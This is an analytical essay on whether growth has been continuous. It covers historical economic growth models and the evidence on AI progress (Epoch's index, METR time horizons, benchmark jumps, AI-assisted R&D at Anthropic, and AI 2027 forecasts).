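where w, a and l are the natural logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the population, and φ is a constant. The Black Death provided an estimate of α, because it killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave an α of 0.70. At that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62 percent. If the population instead grows by 10 percent and wages don't fall, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

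Plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. Productivity had therefore grown little over those three centuries, or the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which suggests that productivity was growing.

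Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero before 1600 and most likely began in that year. The date is uncertain, and their simple model gives a 59 percent chance that growth began before 1640. The estimated size of the later acceleration depends much more on the model than the estimated starting date does.

| Version | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4% a decade, 1600–1810 | 19% a decade after 1810 |
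| Earlier draft | 3% a decade, 1600–1760 | 6% a decade, 1770–1860 |
| Full model, as published | 2% a decade, 1600–1800 | 5% a decade, 1810–1860 |

The middle row comes from a draft of *When Did Growth Begin?*, and the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) gives the same 4 percent as the simple model, followed by a "rapid acceleration". The simple model assumes that land always mattered equally. But steam engines ran on coal, so energy no longer depended on land for firewood and animal feed, and population growth held wages down less. The full model includes capital and lets land become less important over time, at a rate estimated from the modest rise in land rents after 1760. It therefore attributes much of the faster output growth to the declining role of land, and less to productivity.

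The published estimates amount to productivity growth of 0.2 percent a year before 1800 and 0.5 percent afterwards. Gordon estimates that American total factor productivity, a broadly comparable measure, grew 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970. Growth at the technological frontier seems to have taken more than three centuries to rise from zero to its mid-twentieth-century rate. Bouscasse and colleagues assume that wages reflected what workers produced, so a gradually freer labour market would look like rising productivity in their figures. They expect this error to be small.

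### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The English record covers one country and one transition. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) tried to describe all of human history, using 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE. Most are based on population estimates, because people lived close to subsistence for most of that time. Hanson proposed that the economy grows at a steady percentage rate for a long time, until a much faster mode of growth, which starts small, becomes large enough to dominate.

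| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The late date for industry reflects how Hanson combines the modes. He sets total output at (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. A high value of a makes the switch between modes sharp, and a value near zero makes it gradual. He estimates a at 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry, so in his model the Industrial Revolution was only half complete in 2020. He suggests that farming replaced hunting, whereas farming and industry complemented each other.

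The model's average error is 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004. A good fit to the past is weaker evidence than a good forecast, so Hanson also fitted his models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century with the actual result, a 37-fold rise in world output. The model in the table predicted a 22-fold rise, and a version that added four exponential curves together predicted 35-fold.

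Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode brings a similar increase, output will double every one to three weeks. In the final version of his paper, from December 2000, Hanson writes that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. The timing is much less certain than the speed. One way of extrapolating gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and another gave 2067 and 2075. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the transition to the new mode to take about five years.

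The slowdown in world growth since the 1960s is already a problem for Hanson's model, whether or not a new growth mode arrives. When two modes are equally large, his formula puts total growth halfway between their rates, which gives nearly 6 percent a year in 2020. The model implies that output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but in Roodman's data it only doubled.

### Roodman's accelerating curve

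Roodman fitted a single rule to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his model, the percentage growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, apart from depreciation and random shocks. This is the hyperbolic curve with p = 1 + B. He estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

The shocks stand for events such as plagues and lucky inventions, and their effects persist. A society that invents the wheel a thousand years early also makes its later discoveries sooner. Roodman simulated 10,000 alternative histories from 10,000 BCE, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. In a set of 20 simulations, output became infinite before 3000 BCE in one and was still finite in 5000 CE in others.

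When David Roodman's model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by one of his colleagues, the model also gives an even chance that annual growth will reach 30 percent by 2043. Roodman, who doesn't expect infinite output, takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could either grow explosively or collapse, for instance by exhausting natural resources.

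His checks show that the model doesn't describe the industrial era well. He fitted it to the data before each date and compared its forecast with the next figure. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Since 1990, all four figures have been unusually low relative to the forecasts. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so the nineteenth century looks like a real break.

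Recent growth has fallen well short of the hyperbolic curve. On such a curve, the growth rate equals 1/(B × years left before the final date). With 28 years left in 2019, the economy should have been growing about 6.5 percent a year, but its doubling since 2000 implies an average of 3.7 percent. Slate Star Codex's *1960* dates the break to around 1960. Before then, the world economy had been doubling in less and less time. Davidson's explanation, that richer people stopped having more children, would account for the break. It would also mean that Roodman's dates assume a feedback loop that may no longer exist.

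The projected date of infinite output also depends on the data used. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put it at 2052, give or take ten years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates from the first five centuries CE imply a date between 1700 and 2000, while those from the next five centuries imply a date of about 2100.

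### Garfinkel's doubts about the early data

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that nobody knows early growth rates well enough to find a hyperbolic curve in them. He traced the economist Michael Kremer's widely used population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted a growth equation to population before 1700, his estimate of the exponent equivalent to B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean steady exponential growth, so these data can't establish that growth was accelerating at all. Most of the evidence for acceleration must therefore come from the last few centuries.

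Garfinkel thinks it is at least as plausible that growth rose once, during a transition of a few hundred years around the Industrial Revolution. Farming economies relied on plants and animals for energy, did almost no organised research, and had few modern financial or legal institutions. Removing those obstacles could have raised growth even if it had not already been accelerating. The end of the transition would then explain the slowdown since 1960. Garfinkel doesn't forecast a particular growth rate, but he sees less reason than Roodman does to expect another explosion.

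Christiano replied that Garfinkel's argument mostly removes evidence and doesn't show that growth came in steps. A model with several separate eras can fit almost any record, because it has more numbers to adjust. He also compared growth over longer periods. If population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced a 13,000-fold rise. Starting from Roodman's figure of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, that would give 52 billion by year 0, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the years 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise, to 400 million, which is far less absurd. The case for early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for 2,000 years ago, which Christiano accepted could be wrong by a factor of two.

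The English data don't settle this either. Kremer's population figures imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade between 1200 and 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues' best estimate is zero, with a range of −1 to 2 percent that includes Kremer's figure.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, whereas any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. He accepted that growth may speed up in episodes and that all of them may be in the past. But he didn't think episodes made another acceleration less likely, since Hanson's model consists of episodes and produces an even more extreme forecast. Roodman is right that the shape of past growth doesn't settle whether growth will accelerate again, so someone who believes in a one-time transition needs a reason to think nothing similar can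 happen again.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Extrapolating from two or three transitions is so uncertain that it may be more useful to look for signs of a new one. Nordhaus (2021) did this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, where a "singularity" is a point after which computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Nordhaus thinks this depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper. Each improvement in computing then affects a larger part of the economy, so total growth rises even if computing improves at the same rate. In the simulation described in Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* on Overcoming Bias, the elasticity is 1.25, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and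 the number of workers stays the same.

Nordhaus derived six signs that such a process was under way, and Hanson reports that the data contradicted four of them. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes several of the tests:

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster relative to wages | No |
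| Capital rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Capital receives a larger share of income | Yes, but the rise was modest |

Later data are slightly more favourable to a singularity. American productivity growth has picked up since 2019, and capital's share of business output has risen further, though higher profits could explain the rise in capital's share. But the share of business income that goes to computers is falling, which is the most direct evidence on Nordhaus's key question and still suggests an elasticity below 1.

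Nordhaus's tests are good at detecting a gradual acceleration in growth that has already begun. They would give little warning of an acceleration that started only when AI could replace most workers, because the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor would change at that point.

### The odds that history supports

Davidson argues that past accelerations justify giving some probability to another one, even for someone who distrusts every theory of why they happened. The record gives little information about the size of that probability, as a rough calculation shows. Hanson's data start with about 10,000 people living near subsistence, and output has doubled roughly 24 times since then, with two major accelerations, farming and industry. If an acceleration is equally likely in every doubling, the chance is about 8 percent per doubling. At the pace of 2000 to 2019, output will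 double about four times by 2100, which gives a 28 percent chance of another acceleration by then.

With only two cases, though, the usual 90 percent confidence range runs from about 6 to 64 percent. The result also depends on counting doublings instead of years. Counted by years, two accelerations in two million years would give less than a 0.01 percent chance of another by 2100. Counting doublings seems more sensible because a larger economy makes more discoveries each year, but that assumption is part of the theory in dispute. If Garfinkel is right that industrialization was a one-time transition, even 28 percent may be too high.

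The record is more informative about how long such changes take. English productivity began growing about two centuries before it entered its faster phase after 1810. The world economy was doubling roughly once a century during that time, so the change took about two doublings, which would take almost 40 years at the recent pace. Hanson's five-year transition has no precedent at the technological frontier, so any argument for a change that fast has to rest on what AI can do.

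## Whether progress in AI has been smooth

The most direct evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to successive models. Scores on a single benchmark often rise sharply within months. Measures that combine many benchmarks have risen much more steadily, although their rise sped up in 2024 and may be speeding up again.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

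A single benchmark can't track progress for long. According to Epoch AI, most saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Epoch therefore combines benchmarks, 41 in the version its overview describes, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). When the same models have been tested on two benchmarks, Epoch can work out which is harder, and this lets it compare models that were never tested on the same one.

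An S-shaped curve connects the index to the score on each benchmark. In its simplest form, it is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's index value, D is the value at which a model would score 50 percent, and a is how steeply scores rise around that point. Suppose that D is 140. If a is 0.2, models at 130 and 150 score 12 and 88 percent. If a is 0.5, they score under 1 percent and over 99 percent. As Epoch points out, a steep curve means that a little extra ability goes a long way and the benchmark will saturate quickly.

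Epoch sets the index's arbitrary scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, puts GPT-4 at 122 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can move old scores by a few points. An earlier edition, for example, had GPT-4 at about 126.

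Epoch analyzed data going back to December 2021 and found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of roughly 90 percent. The slower rate is less reliable because estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth then stayed close to the faster rate, at 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch's September 2026 update. Claude Fable 5.2 is about half a year ahead of a line drawn at that rate from GPT-5, but one model can't show whether the trend has changed.

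None of this comes close to the ten-year jump that AI Impacts counts as a discontinuity. At 14 points a year, a jump that size would require a model to beat its predecessors by about 140 points, almost three times the total rise since GPT-4.

The 2024 shift may still have been more than a change in slope. Epoch fitted several curves, including a hyperbola, to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This looks more like a new method with its own faster trend than a single, gradually accelerating trend, and it resembles what happened to superconductors after 1987.

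### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. It isn't how long the model itself runs. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempted each task about eight times. METR then fitted a logistic curve to the results:

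chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, tasks must be a quarter as long as h for the model to succeed 80 percent of the time. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed 80 percent of the time on four-hour tasks, and the four-hour figure is more useful to an employer.

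METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with new tasks and estimates for 14 models, puts GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at more than 3.5 hours. The speed of the trend depends heavily on the starting point chosen.

| Period | Time to double | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

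METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. That is about a third of one doubling, so it changes these rates only a little. Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Globaia's copy of the METR data gives 129 days for the period since 2023, and the UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon.

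METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the highest estimate in Globaia's copy of METR's series, from April 2026, is already about 17 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate the fitted curve to estimate the task length at which the model's success rate would fall to half. The series therefore can't show whether the trend continued in the stronger models that companies released later in 2026.

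A constant pace on Epoch's index is compatible with exponential growth in METR's horizon. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it doubles almost three times a year, while the index rises by about 14 points, so each doubling corresponds to about five points. Much the same progress therefore appears as a straight line when plotted on the index and as an exponential curve when plotted in hours.

### How a pass mark turns gradual gains into a jump

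Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which people can solve every environment, looks much more like a series of jumps. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 percent at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September. These scores used the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a different harness that used OpenAI's tools for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day. The 37-point difference came from the setup, so comparing 99.9 percent with the March score would greatly exaggerate how much the models had improved.

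Even the like-for-like rise looks less abrupt on a logistic scale, where each step multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They rose about 86-fold in the roughly four months to 24 July, or about threefold a month, and almost fourfold in the next six weeks, or about 2.7-fold a month. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, but they are close to what steady growth in ability would produce if scores followed a steep S-shaped curve.

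The curve would have to be very steep, though. If the index rose by only 7 points in those six months, a would be about 0.8, and at that pace a benchmark that steep would go from 10 to 90 percent in about five months. Models may also have improved faster at this kind of task than at others, perhaps because companies began working on it, and a broad index would average that out.

Scores can rise this sharply because many tasks are graded pass or fail. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model must get all of them right, and mistakes are independent. At 90 percent reliability per step, the model completes the task 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99 percent, it completes the task 82 percent of the time.

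| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Number of steps it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

The last column behaves like METR's horizon. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible task about ten times as long, so if engineers halve the error rate at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at the same intervals. In Karpathy's experience, each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of work. If that is true of AI in general, constant effort would make the horizon grow exponentially.

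Real steps aren't independent. A model that corrects half its mistakes effectively has half the error rate, and one misunderstanding at the start can ruin every later step. These complications don't change the main point. An employer who needs a whole task done correctly may find AI useless one year and valuable the next, even if the model improved no faster than before. The jump in usefulness is real for the user, but it isn't evidence of a jump in the underlying technology.

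### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued in 2022 and 2023 about whether progress in AI had been smooth. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), then improved sharply. If abilities appeared like this, nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

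Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of these jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, such as whether the whole answer matched exactly. When the researchers gave partial credit for each correct digit, the same models improved smoothly.

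Scoring does not explain every sudden jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) showed that some of these thresholds can be predicted. When they gave small models extra training on a task, the ability appeared earlier, which let them predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

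This foresight is useful but limited. If training compute grows about fivefold a year, as Globaia reports, a factor of four gives less than a year's warning. The dispute has left forecasters with a fairly good method for predicting average performance and a much weaker one for predicting when a particular ability will cross its threshold.

### Where better algorithms came from

The smooth trends might also hide large steps in the underlying methods. Economists and AI forecasters often treat algorithmic progress, the fall in computation needed to reach a given performance, as the sum of many small improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by removing well-known innovations from a modern language model one at a time and measuring how much efficiency the model lost.

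A previous estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. The innovations that Gundlach and colleagues removed from small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Together, these leave most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

Much of the missing progress came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, the advantages of the Adam training method over an older method, and of recent transformers over early ones, stayed about the same at every scale. Extrapolating to larger models, Gundlach and colleagues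 could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

A single invention can therefore produce years of apparently steady progress. Suppose a new design's advantage grows tenfold whenever computing power grows 1,000-fold. If companies increase computing power fivefold a year, the 1,000-fold increase takes a little over four years, and measured efficiency improves by about 70 percent a year even if nobody invents anything else. The benefits of an abrupt invention can thus arrive gradually, as companies buy more chips. This supports both Christiano's expectation of smooth progress in performance and Yudkowsky's claim that a few key ideas matter most.

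It also weakens one argument for runaway progress through software alone. If the largest gains appear only in large models, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would gain less from better algorithms than the historical average suggests. But the estimate depends on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger models, and it ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

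*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, reports that the company's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. According to The Decoder, Anthropic concedes that this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was a fourfold gain in output, though the company thinks the true figure is lower.

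METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that eight times as much code still implies research has more than doubled in speed. Code is useful mainly alongside experiments and decisions, so engineers would have little reason to merge so much more of it if nothing else had sped up. For example, if a 1 percent rise in code raised research output by a third of a percent, eight times the code would double research output. The argument assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, but Anthropic says Claude's code was somewhat worse than people's in late 2025. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

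People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI has improved a great deal since, but METR has struggled to repeat the experiment. METR (2026) explained in February that many developers now refuse to take part because they would have to do some tasks without AI. The developers who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the effect. Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own judgment of how much AI helps them. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

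Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude does, dividing the work into 378 kinds of task and rating each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full automation). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request and a person approves the result. From March to August 2026, the monthly share of work that Claude led was 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26 percent. Claude assigns the ratings itself, but they were within one level of staff ratings 97 percent of the time. The measure counts work only once Claude leads it, so a jump like the one from 3 to 12 percent in a month may reflect many tasks reaching that level together. It also doesn't measure how fast the work goes.

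The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the twofold estimate that Salvaggio discusses. Tom Cunningham and three colleagues spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

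| Evidence | Size of effect | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | Self-reported by Anthropic |
| Gain in output, staff survey | 4 times (median) | Self-reported by employees |
| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times (average) | Self-reported to METR by employees |
| Anthropic's progress on its own index | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's scores |
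| The same, with other companies' models added | 1.4 times | METR |
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 | METR's judgement |

Weak links would produce a gap like the one between 12 times and 2 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the employees' figure had doubled within a few months, yet nobody claims that the models now improve 12 times as fast. Progress also depends on computing power, choosing the right experiments and waiting for them to finish.

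METR's central figure depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The lower figure of 1.4 would be closer to the truth if Anthropic had only been catching up with its competitors, but too low if those competitors had tuned their earlier models to these benchmarks more than Anthropic did. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only public models could reasonably find one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. When internal models are included, the trend looks like a sustained acceleration.

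Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR concluded that the company's August 2026 public risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate review of that report, METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the heavy redactions by saying that the details would help other companies go faster.

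METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration is a judgement, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. On that estimate, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In September, Naam was much more sceptical. He saw no improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, and his estimate of the feedback loop's strength implied an m of only 0.1 to 0.2, where m is the number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. A 1.7-fold speed-up would correspond to an m of about 0.4, since 1/(1 − 0.4) is about 1.7. But if the total acceleration is only 1.4-fold and AI is responsible for the same share, m is about 0.24, which is only slightly above Naam's range and, like the other values, below 1.

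Converting a speed-up into m this way assumes that the extra pace comes from a loop, which nobody has shown yet. Companies might have gained once from adopting coding agents and then continued at a new, constant pace. If Anthropic's pace had jumped from 15 to 29 points a year and stayed there, its models would have gained 14.5 points after six months and 29 after twelve. If the pace had instead risen evenly from 15 to 43 over the year, they would have gained 11 points after six months and the same 29 after twelve. The two paths differ by 3.5 points at six months, while Epoch's uncertainty range for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost 7 points wide. Yet by the end of the year, Anthropic would be improving its models at about twice the old pace in the first case and almost three times in the second.

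METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would clearly stop further acceleration within a year. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also warns that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI may be improving faster than at messier work. The pace also surprised forecasters who follow these trends closely. According to Globaia, three months before the assessment, even the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had given a pace this fast less than a 4 percent chance.

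## How forecasts of transformation depend on continuity

Every forecast of AI's effects assumes that some pattern from the past will continue. Some forecasters assume that AI's abilities will keep doubling at their recent pace, and others assume that each doubling will take less time than the last. Many economists assume that making work cheaper will raise output by about as much as it has in the past. Forecasters who use the same data but make different assumptions can arrive at dates for transformative change that are decades apart.

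*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how technology changes in general, not about AI itself. One of its examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Another is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepts that each technology eventually levels off but expects a faster-improving one to follow, so he forecasts that human and artificial intelligence will merge in the mid-2040s. The argument fits long-range forecasts like these well, but forecasts for the next year or two depend more on evidence about AI itself. METR's findings at Anthropic, for example, moved some of these short-range forecasts by a year or more.

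### Extending a doubling time

The simplest method assumes a constant doubling time. METR measured a 50 percent time horizon of about 16 hours for the best models of spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times to reach it.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date, counting from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days, the pace since 2024 | 300 days | January 2027 |
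| Four months, close to later estimates | 410 days | May 2027 |
| 207 days, close to the pace since 2019 | 700 days | March 2028 |

The choice of period moves the date by 13 months. Forecasters who think reasoning models started a new trend in 2024 should use the shorter doubling times, while those who think the models brought a temporary burst should use the longest.

The required success rate matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If that gap of another 3.4 doublings stays the same, an employer who needs month-long tasks done correctly 80 percent of the time has to wait twice as long, until late 2027, mid-2028 or early 2030.

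The date also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50 percent horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. That is 4.3 doublings, so the best models' horizon on such work may already exceed a working month. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. The factor of 20 supports his objection, because it shows that tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI.

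Reaching a month-long horizon would not by itself change the economy. Suppose a model succeeds at half of all month-long projects, and a person needs 40 hours to check each attempt. A firm would spend an average of 80 hours checking for each success, and would save about half of the 167 hours a person would need to do the project. If each check took 100 hours, the firm would do better to have people do the work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that readers had wrongly taken METR's trend as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years, though the trend implied little about that. The trend has since sped up, but the criticism still holds.

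### Letting the doubling time shrink

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpassing people. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely single year, but that his median had moved to 2028 and other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

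The forecasting model behind the scenario allowed each doubling of the time horizon to take less time than the one before. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version by the same group, gives two reasons for this: AI should speed up AI research, and an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. It also gives a reason to expect doublings to take longer, since growth in chips, investment, energy and the number of researchers may slow.

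The table shows how much the assumption matters if the horizon starts at 16 hours and the first doubling takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach a working month | Time to reach a 40-year career | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 1.0 years | 2.4 years | After 3.3 years |
| The same time | 1.1 years | 4.1 years | Never |
| 10% more time than the last | 1.3 years | 7.4 years | Never |

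The three paths are almost impossible to tell apart in the first year, then separate quickly. The first row is a hyperbolic curve with p of only about 1.15.

A serious objection to this kind of curve is that AI's present ability has no effect on the date at which the horizon becomes infinite. That date depends only on the length of the first doubling and how fast the doublings are assumed to shrink. In the table's first row, it is 3.3 years away whether the horizon starts at 16 hours or 16 seconds. The argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite also doesn't show when the doublings will start to shrink. They could stay the same length for ten years first.

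The group itself came to see these problems. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasts. People disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards, and nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to take over all coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

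| Assumptions | Full automation of coding |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| The same, but doubling every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| The same as the first row, but current uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The 3.5-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The 1.04 figure is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, based on a METR study that probably understated the benefit. Plausible estimates of current uplift therefore change the forecast date by almost two years, even under the same growth assumption, so measuring current productivity carefully is more useful than fitting a more sophisticated curve.

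### How the *AI 2027* forecasts have changed and fared

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions, although the table mixes model results with personal judgements, and its last milestone is more demanding than the others.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI does all coding | Model medians of 2027 to 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI does all coding | 2032 in the new model |
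| April 2026 | AI does all coding | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI replaces all researchers at an AI company | All authors: likely in 2027 |

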